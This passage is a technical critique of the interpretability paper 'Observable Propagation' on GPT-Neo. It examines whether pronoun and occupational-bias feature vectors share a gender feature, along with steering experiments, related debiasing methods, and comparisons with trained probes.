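The coefficients are close to the slopes, and the largest error is about 8%, at 17::14. The measured r² is a little below the squared cosine for all three heads, so real activations are not spread quite evenly. The unexplained variance is between 1.3 and 1.8 times what even spreading would give. This is good agreement, given that the activations come from real text and the theorem assumes random directions.

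(The lengths in the earlier table imply slightly lower coefficients of 0.67, 0.76 and 0.73. Different estimates of the LayerNorm scaling could account for the gap.)

However, this test was easy. At 17::14, the part of the n_obj vector perpendicular to the n_subj vector is only about 15% as long as the part parallel to it, so the two dot products would rise and fall together on almost any text. A pair of vectors 60 degrees apart would be a much harder test, because the slope would depend heavily on how the activations are distributed.

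The test also compares two dot products inside the model rather than logits, so it can't show that a head's effects on the two observables have the same ratio. The patching results allow a rough check. At 17::14 and 13::11, the effect on n_obj is about 0.6 times the effect on n_subj, somewhat below the coefficients. At 15::13 the ratio is about 1.55, almost double the coefficient of 0.80. The two sets of prompts have different wording, so the head may attend differently in each, which the coefficient can't account for.

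### When a high cosine means a shared feature

Dunefsky and Cohan conclude from the cosine similarities that GPT-Neo uses the same features to choose subject and object pronouns. They also argue that any two observables with highly correlated outputs probably share features. This second argument is weaker, since a correlation can come from the data rather than from shared features. For example, if the first two entries of every activation are equal, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) always give the same value, although they are at right angles. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the data.

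The two pronoun observables have a cosine similarity of only 0.57 just after the unembedding matrix. The four heads with the longest vectors raise it to between 0.935 and 0.988, the four highest values among all the heads. One natural explanation is that the observables share a part that concerns gender and differ in a part that concerns grammar. A head that transmits the shared part much more strongly than the differing part would produce vectors that are both long and nearly parallel. If we treat the two vectors as equally long, head 17::14 must amplify their shared part about seven times as much as their difference.

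But a head can also produce high cosines for reasons that have nothing to do with gender. Suppose its OV matrix has rank one, so that W_OV = σ u v^T for a number σ and two vectors u and v. Carrying any vector q back through the head gives

W_OV^T q = σ (u·q) v

The result is always a multiple of v, so the feature vectors for pronouns, colours and punctuation would all have a cosine similarity of 1 or −1 with one another, unless one of them was zero.

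A matrix doesn't have to be exactly rank one for this to happen. For example, a head's matrix might multiply the first entry of a vector by 10 and leave the second unchanged. The observables (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so they have nothing in common, but carrying them back through this head gives (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.98, which is as high as the values for the pronoun heads.

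In preliminary experiments in 2023, Dunefsky measured, for each of three heads, how closely the feature vectors lined up with the singular directions of the head's OV matrix. If one direction has by far the largest singular value, most feature vectors will line up with it.

- At 15::13, both pronoun vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the leading direction. This is what a dominant direction would produce, so the worry is most serious here.
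- At 17::14, the n_subj vector lines up best with the second direction (0.82), followed by the fourth (0.47) and only then the leading one (0.29).
- At 13::11, no alignment is higher than 0.65. The n_subj vector is mostly a mixture of the third, fourth and fifth directions.

A dominant direction is therefore an unlikely explanation for the high cosine similarity at 13::11, and not a very good one at 17::14. Looking only for the nearest singular direction can also be misleading. At 13::11, the nearest direction is the fifth for n_subj and the fourth for n_obj. These are at right angles, so the two tasks would seem unrelated, yet their feature vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.935.

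Another of Dunefsky's preliminary results is evidence against one direction dominating the matrix at head 15::13. The feature vector for " actress" against " actor" and the one for " nurse" against " programmer" had a cosine similarity of 0.49 at that head. If one direction dominated completely, the value would have been close to 1 or −1. The result doesn't rule out a dominant direction at other heads, because 0.49 was the highest value for any head and several had values below −0.75, which a dominant direction could also produce.

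The proper control is to send an unrelated observable, such as " cat" against " dog", through the same head and compare its feature vector with the one for n_subj. Repeating this for a few thousand random pairs of tokens would show how often a cosine of 0.98 occurs by chance, and would take very little time because the calculation needs only the weights. *Observable Propagation* reports no such control. Without it, the evidence for a shared pronoun feature is good at 13::11 and somewhat less certain at the other heads.

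The control matters even more for chains of heads. If a matrix stretches one direction three times as much as any other, applying it twice stretches that direction nine times as much. Chains of different heads can have the same effect when their strongest directions line up. Dunefsky and Cohan used path patching on a pair of prompts to find the paths 6::6 → 9::1 → 13::11 for n_subj and 6::6 → 13::11 for n_obj. The feature vectors for these paths have a cosine similarity of 0.952. The two tasks may both use a gender feature that 6::6 reads from the name, but both paths also begin and end with the same heads, which could have made the vectors more similar. The same uncertainty applies to the match between pronouns and occupations, which also depends on paths through 6::6.

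Research on GPT-2 small makes a shared feature more plausible. Ahmad and colleagues found a single singular direction in head 10::9 that writes toward " her", " she", " herself" and " hers". Its average activation was 0.65 on prompts that called for " she" and −0.27 on prompts that called for " he", so the model uses it to tell the two pronouns apart. When they replaced the activations of such directions with the averages for the opposite gender and amplified the directions strongly enough, nearly all of the model's pronoun predictions flipped.

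These experiments used a smaller model and tested only subject pronouns, so they don't establish that GPT-Neo has the same feature. They also assume that singular directions are the right units. Ahmad and colleagues trained a mask that keeps or suppresses each direction, and about 3% of the directions were enough to reproduce most of the model's pronoun predictions. But the mask can't isolate a single direction that combines several singular directions, as the pronoun vectors at 13::11 do.

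Even a direction that both pronouns share may have no role in the task. At head 18::11, the false alarm, the subject and object vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.983, the second highest of any head. That head would read almost the same information from a name for both pronouns, but the model's answer hardly depends on it.

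## Gender bias, steering and the comparison with trained probes

A language model must use a name's usual gender to choose the right pronoun. There is much less reason for it to use gender when predicting someone's job. Dunefsky and Cohan used ObProp to find out whether GPT-Neo uses the same internal signal for both predictions.

### From names to jobs

Their observable for occupational bias compares three stereotypically female jobs with three stereotypically male ones:

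n_bias = (" nurse" + " teacher" + " secretary") − (" programmer" + " engineer" + " doctor")

Each word here stands for that token's logit. The 600 prompts combine the same 200 names as before with three new templates, such as "My friend [NAME] is an excellent".

The average score was −2.95 for male names and 5.01 for female names. The gap of 7.96 is a sum over three pairs of words, or about 2.65 logits per pair. Replacing a typical male name with a female one therefore multiplies the odds of a female-stereotyped job over a male-stereotyped one by about 14. An unbiased model would give both groups of names the same score, but that score need not be zero, because some of these words are more common than others whoever the sentence is about.

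Path patching on a single pair of prompts identified paths that start at the name and go through head 6::6 and then head 9::1. Some pass through the layer 1 MLP before reaching 6::6. After 9::1 the paths spread through many later components, including several MLPs, but their feature vectors at the name were all nearly parallel.

The n_bias vector for the path 6::6 → 9::1 → … has a cosine similarity of 0.966 with the n_subj vector for the path 6::6 → 9::1 → 13::11. When both paths begin with the layer 1 MLP, the similarity is 0.977. *Observable Propagation* concludes that the model uses the same features to predict pronouns and jobs.

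The figures alone don't establish that. Both paths share their first two heads, which might turn any observable toward the same direction, and the paper again reports no control with an unrelated observable. The figure of 0.977 adds little to 0.966, because two nearly parallel vectors usually stay nearly parallel when sent back through one more shared component.

One of Dunefsky's preliminary results from 2023 shows that head 6::6 doesn't force every observable into one direction by itself. When Dunefsky considered only the head's direct effect on the output, the vectors for " actress" against " actor" and for " nurse" against " programmer" had a cosine similarity of −0.06 there. The similarity rose to 0.954 for longer paths, but those paths also shared a second head, 15::13, which could have caused the increase.

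### Does the vector track what the model does?

Dunefsky and Cohan then ran the model on the 600 prompts. They took the dot product of the n_bias vector with the activation at each name and compared it with the model's final n_bias score. The r² between the two was 0.88.

The r² of 0.88 shows that the vector is relevant to the model's choice of jobs, which a cosine similarity cannot show. But the prompts fall into two groups with very different average scores, so any direction that separates male from female names would predict the scores well. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 1.5, a name's gender alone would also give an r² of 0.88. Reporting r² separately for each gender would show whether the vector also predicts which women's names the model links most strongly to nursing.

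Observable Propagation searched about a million tokens of ordinary text to see what else the vector responds to. The highest values came mostly from female names such as " Rita", " Catherine" and " Mary", and from the endings of names, such as the "a" in "Phillipa". That "a" also appears in many words unrelated to women, so the activation must include information from earlier in the name. The lowest values came mostly from words such as " husband", " brother", " son" and " his".

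This is good evidence that the direction concerns gender, since nobody chose the text with gender in mind. But the two ends don't quite match. If the vector measured only gender, we might expect " wife" and " sister" near the top and male names near the bottom. It may instead measure a mixture of "female" and "is a name". Female names would then score highest and male common nouns lowest, with male names and female nouns in between. The templates can't reveal such a mixture because every prompt contains a name.

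### Steering with the vectors

Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. A researcher replaces the residual stream x at one token with x + αy, where y is the feature vector, and runs the rest of the model as usual. This raises the dot product with y by α‖y‖². If the path were linear and no other path depended on that direction, the observable would change in proportion to α.

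In the 2023 trials, Dunefsky added and subtracted the pronoun vectors, scaled by 50, at heads 17::14, 15::13 and 13::11. Every intervention moved the pronoun score in the predicted direction, but the effects were far from linear. At 13::11, adding the n_subj vector raised the score by 12.7 logits, while subtracting it lowered the score by only 4.1. At 17::14, the changes were 87.5 and −100.8. Swapping a male name for a female one changes the direct contribution of 17::14 by about 5 logits, so these interventions took the model far outside its normal range.

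Dunefsky and Cohan later added the n_bias vector to male names. In a linear model, one dose would have been enough to close the gap between male and female names:

| Names | Average n_bias score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Male, unchanged | −2.95 | 0% |
| Male, one dose | −0.55 | 30% |
| Male, two doses | 4.88 | 98% |
| Female, unchanged | 5.01 | |

The first dose raised the score by 2.40 and the second by 5.43. MLPs could explain the larger second increase, since a neuron that is saturated for male names would hardly respond to the first dose but might respond strongly to the second. Changes in attention are another possibility. LayerNorm can't easily explain it, because each further addition has less effect as the norm of the residual stream grows.

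The double dose also raised the average pronoun score for male names from −5.14 to 4.88. Typically, " he" was about 170 times as likely as " she" before steering, and " she" was about 130 times as likely as " he" afterwards.

This is stronger evidence for a shared feature than the cosine similarities, because Dunefsky and Cohan changed one thing and both predictions changed. They conclude from this that low-compute attempts to remove bias while a model is running will probably also damage correct pronoun prediction, perhaps inevitably.

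The experiment supports that conclusion less well. The double dose in effect turned male names into female ones, so it is unsurprising that the pronouns changed too. Removing bias only requires male and female names to get the same job score, which doesn't have to be done at the name. The name's gender has to reach both predictions, but later heads use it to produce different words, so one could intervene after the paths split.

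Even at the name, the two vectors aren't identical. Their cosine similarity is 0.966, so a push at right angles to the n_subj vector can change n_bias without changing n_subj. To change n_bias by the same amount as a push along the n_bias vector, it has to be about 3.9 times as long (1 divided by the sine of the angle between the vectors). This calculation covers only these two paths, and a longer push is more likely to disturb something else.

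### An earlier attempt to separate them

In the 2023 trials, Dunefsky tried to reduce bias without losing grammatical gender, by lowering the score of " nurse" relative to " programmer" while raising that of " actress" relative to " actor". Dunefsky looked for heads whose vectors for the two comparisons had a strongly negative coupling coefficient, so that lowering one score should raise the other.

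At head 17::6 the coefficient was −0.52. Subtracting 300 times the " nurse" against " programmer" vector lowered the score for " nurse" against " programmer" by 3.6 logits and raised the score for " actress" against " actor" by 2.8. Judging by its position in the prompt, the steered token was " an" rather than the name, so the intervention came after the model had processed the name. Three other heads gave smaller changes in the desired directions. Dunefsky found the heads and multipliers partly by trial and error, and not every head worked.

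The result shows that the two scores can move in opposite directions, which would be hard if every part of the model treated them as the same. However, the averages combine male and female names, so they don't separate raising " actress" after "Judy", which is an improvement, from raising it after "Mike", which is a mistake.

Lowering " nurse" for everyone doesn't necessarily reduce bias either. Suppose the score for " nurse" against " programmer" is 3 for Judy and −3 for Mike. Subtracting 3.6 from both gives −0.6 and −6.6, so the model now favours " programmer" for both, but their scores still differ by 6. To show that steering reduced the bias, Dunefsky would have needed to report results for each gender separately.

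### Can newer methods avoid the damage?

Larger models show the same entanglement. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared stereotyped gender, as in "The nurse is nice, isn't she", with factual gender, as in "The sister is nice, isn't she". In Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, they looked for the smallest set of connections that could reproduce most of each prediction. The connections for one kind of gender often worked for the other. For example, the connections Llama used to name the gender of stereotyped subjects fully reproduced its performance when a pronoun revealed the gender.

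They then switched off the 50 neurons that mattered most for Llama's stereotyped predictions. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, and most of the lost probability moved to neutral words. This would have counted as a success on a benchmark that tested only stereotypes, but the average probability of the correct answer on factual prompts also fell, from 91% to 80%. The model now preferred the wrong gender on about 5% of those factual prompts, up from none.

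Veloso and Schütze chose the neurons for their role in stereotypes and did not try to spare factual gender. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to spare it in *Dual Debiasing*, where they edited MLP weights in the upper-middle layers of several Llama models. Their method finds directions that correlate with the stereotypes attached to 219 professions and removes all but a few that carry a relatively strong signal of factual gender. It learns that signal from pairs such as "king" and "queen".

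To measure the result, they fitted a line that predicts the probability of "he" minus that of "she" from human ratings of each word's stereotyped and factual gender. The two coefficients show how strongly the model relies on each. These are the results for Llama 2 13B:

| Version | Reliance on stereotypes | Reliance on factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Edited without protecting factual gender | 0.098 | 0.159 |
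| Edited with protection | 0.119 | 0.206 |

With protection, the edit cut the model's reliance on stereotypes by 51% and its reliance on factual gender by 36%. Without protection, it cut them by 60% and 51%, respectively. Protection improves the trade-off, but the edit still removes over a third of the model's reliance on factual gender, which it should use. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that factual gender is concentrated in a few directions while stereotypes are spread over many, which may be why the two can be partly separated. Their test involves predicting a pronoun from a job, whereas n_bias involves predicting a job from a name, so the trade-off in GPT-Neo could be better or worse.

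Steering does better at a different goal, changing the gender while keeping the profession. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), adding a vector just before Llama-2-7B's output layer made the model favour words of the target gender in 92.6% of cases. A probe could still identify the profession as accurately as before (56.2%). But a new probe could also recover the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% without steering. Pushing the two groups in opposite directions can make them swap places and end up further apart, so a newly trained probe can still distinguish them. The paper's own nonlinear method reduced the new probe's accuracy on gender to 63.3%, but accuracy on professions fell to 49.5%.

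None of this tests whether the model still links women with nursing. The model could keep its information about professions along with the stereotypes attached to them.

Free-form text brings further problems. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) reports a manual check of 47 texts from a Gemma-3-4B-it steered to counter gender stereotypes, and sorts all 47 into types of failure. The most common, with 25 cases, was a trade-off between changing the text and staying faithful to it. In another 11, the steering was entangled with other properties. Given "Boys are careless", the steered model replied that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility, which extends the insult to everyone instead of countering it.

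Dunefsky and Cohan's warning about low-effort debiasing has held up fairly well, but "inevitably" is too strong because methods designed to preserve factual information about gender do less damage.

### ObProp against trained probes

Dunefsky and Cohan also used three tasks to compare ObProp vectors with directions from linear or logistic regression trained on activations from the same layer.

- **Pronouns.** The task is to predict GPT-Neo's n_subj score from the activation at the name on the 600 pronoun prompts. The vector comes from the path 6::6 → 9::1 → 13::11. (An appendix gives the last head as 13::1, probably a misprint.)
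- **Political parties.** The prompts have the form "[NAME] is a", with the names of 40 well-known Democrats and 40 well-known Republicans. The observable is the logit of " Democrat" minus the logit of " Republican", and the vector comes from head 15::8.
- **Programming languages.** The task is to tell C from Python in 730 pieces of code, each 128 tokens long. The vector comes from head 16::9.

The observable for code compares two tokens, "):" and "){". A Python function might begin `def foo(bar, baz):`, while a C function might begin `int foo(float bar, char* baz){`. The model has to identify the language to choose between the two endings. Dunefsky and Cohan averaged the activations over all 128 tokens and took the dot product with the feature vector. Most of those tokens are far from the end of a function's first line, so this tests whether a feature vector derived from one punctuation choice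 is a general signal for the language.

It does. For code, they measured the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a random Python sample scores higher than a random C sample:

| Task | ObProp | Regression | Regression training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject pronouns | r² = 0.945 | r² = 0.945 | 60 prompts |
| Political parties | r² = 0.427 | r² = 0.295 | 60 of the 80 names |
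| C against Python | AUC = 0.9974 | AUC = 0.9971 | 50 code samples |

For pronouns and code, the training sizes are the amounts of data that regression needed to match ObProp. Sixty prompts are not many, especially when a template can produce them. The targets for pronouns and parties are the model's own logit differences, so those tasks need no hand labeling. ObProp does reduce the data needed, but this would matter more for a task in which suitable examples are hard to find.

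The code result is the most striking of the three because the observable does not refer to either language. The task is also easy, since C and Python differ in semicolons, braces, keywords and much else, so many directions might separate them almost perfectly. Testing vectors from a few unrelated observables would show how unusual 0.9974 is. The test's target is the true language rather than the model's output, so the result shows that the vector contains the information but not how much the model relies on it.

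ObProp has a clear advantage only on the party task, and the comparison there is uneven. Dunefsky and Cohan scored the ObProp vector on all 80 names but the regression vector only on the 20 held out from its training. With only 20 names, the regression vector's r² of 0.295 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.63, which includes ObProp's 0.427. The paper reports only one split of the names, and another split could have given quite a different result. A fairer test would score both vectors on the same held-out names and repeat this over many splits.

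The paper doesn't explain the choice of heads 15::8 and 16::9. If they were the heads that did best on the test data out of many tried, their scores would be too high. For parties, luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the best of 384 random directions would typically reach an r² of about 0.12 on 80 names. But picking the best of several directions that all carry some information about parties could explain much of the lead over regression. Choosing the head with the longest feature vector, or choosing it on a separate set of names, would avoid the problem.

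Regression is also a weak baseline when data are this scarce. It fits 2,048 weights to 60 examples, so without further constraints it can fit the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways. A simpler method subtracts the average activation for one class from the average for the other, for instance the Republican average from the Democratic average. This requires no fitting and often works well with few examples. The first version of *Observable Propagation* compared ObProp only with regression. Dunefsky and Cohan added the mean-difference method in the 2024 version and still concluded that ObProp outperforms traditional methods when there is little data.
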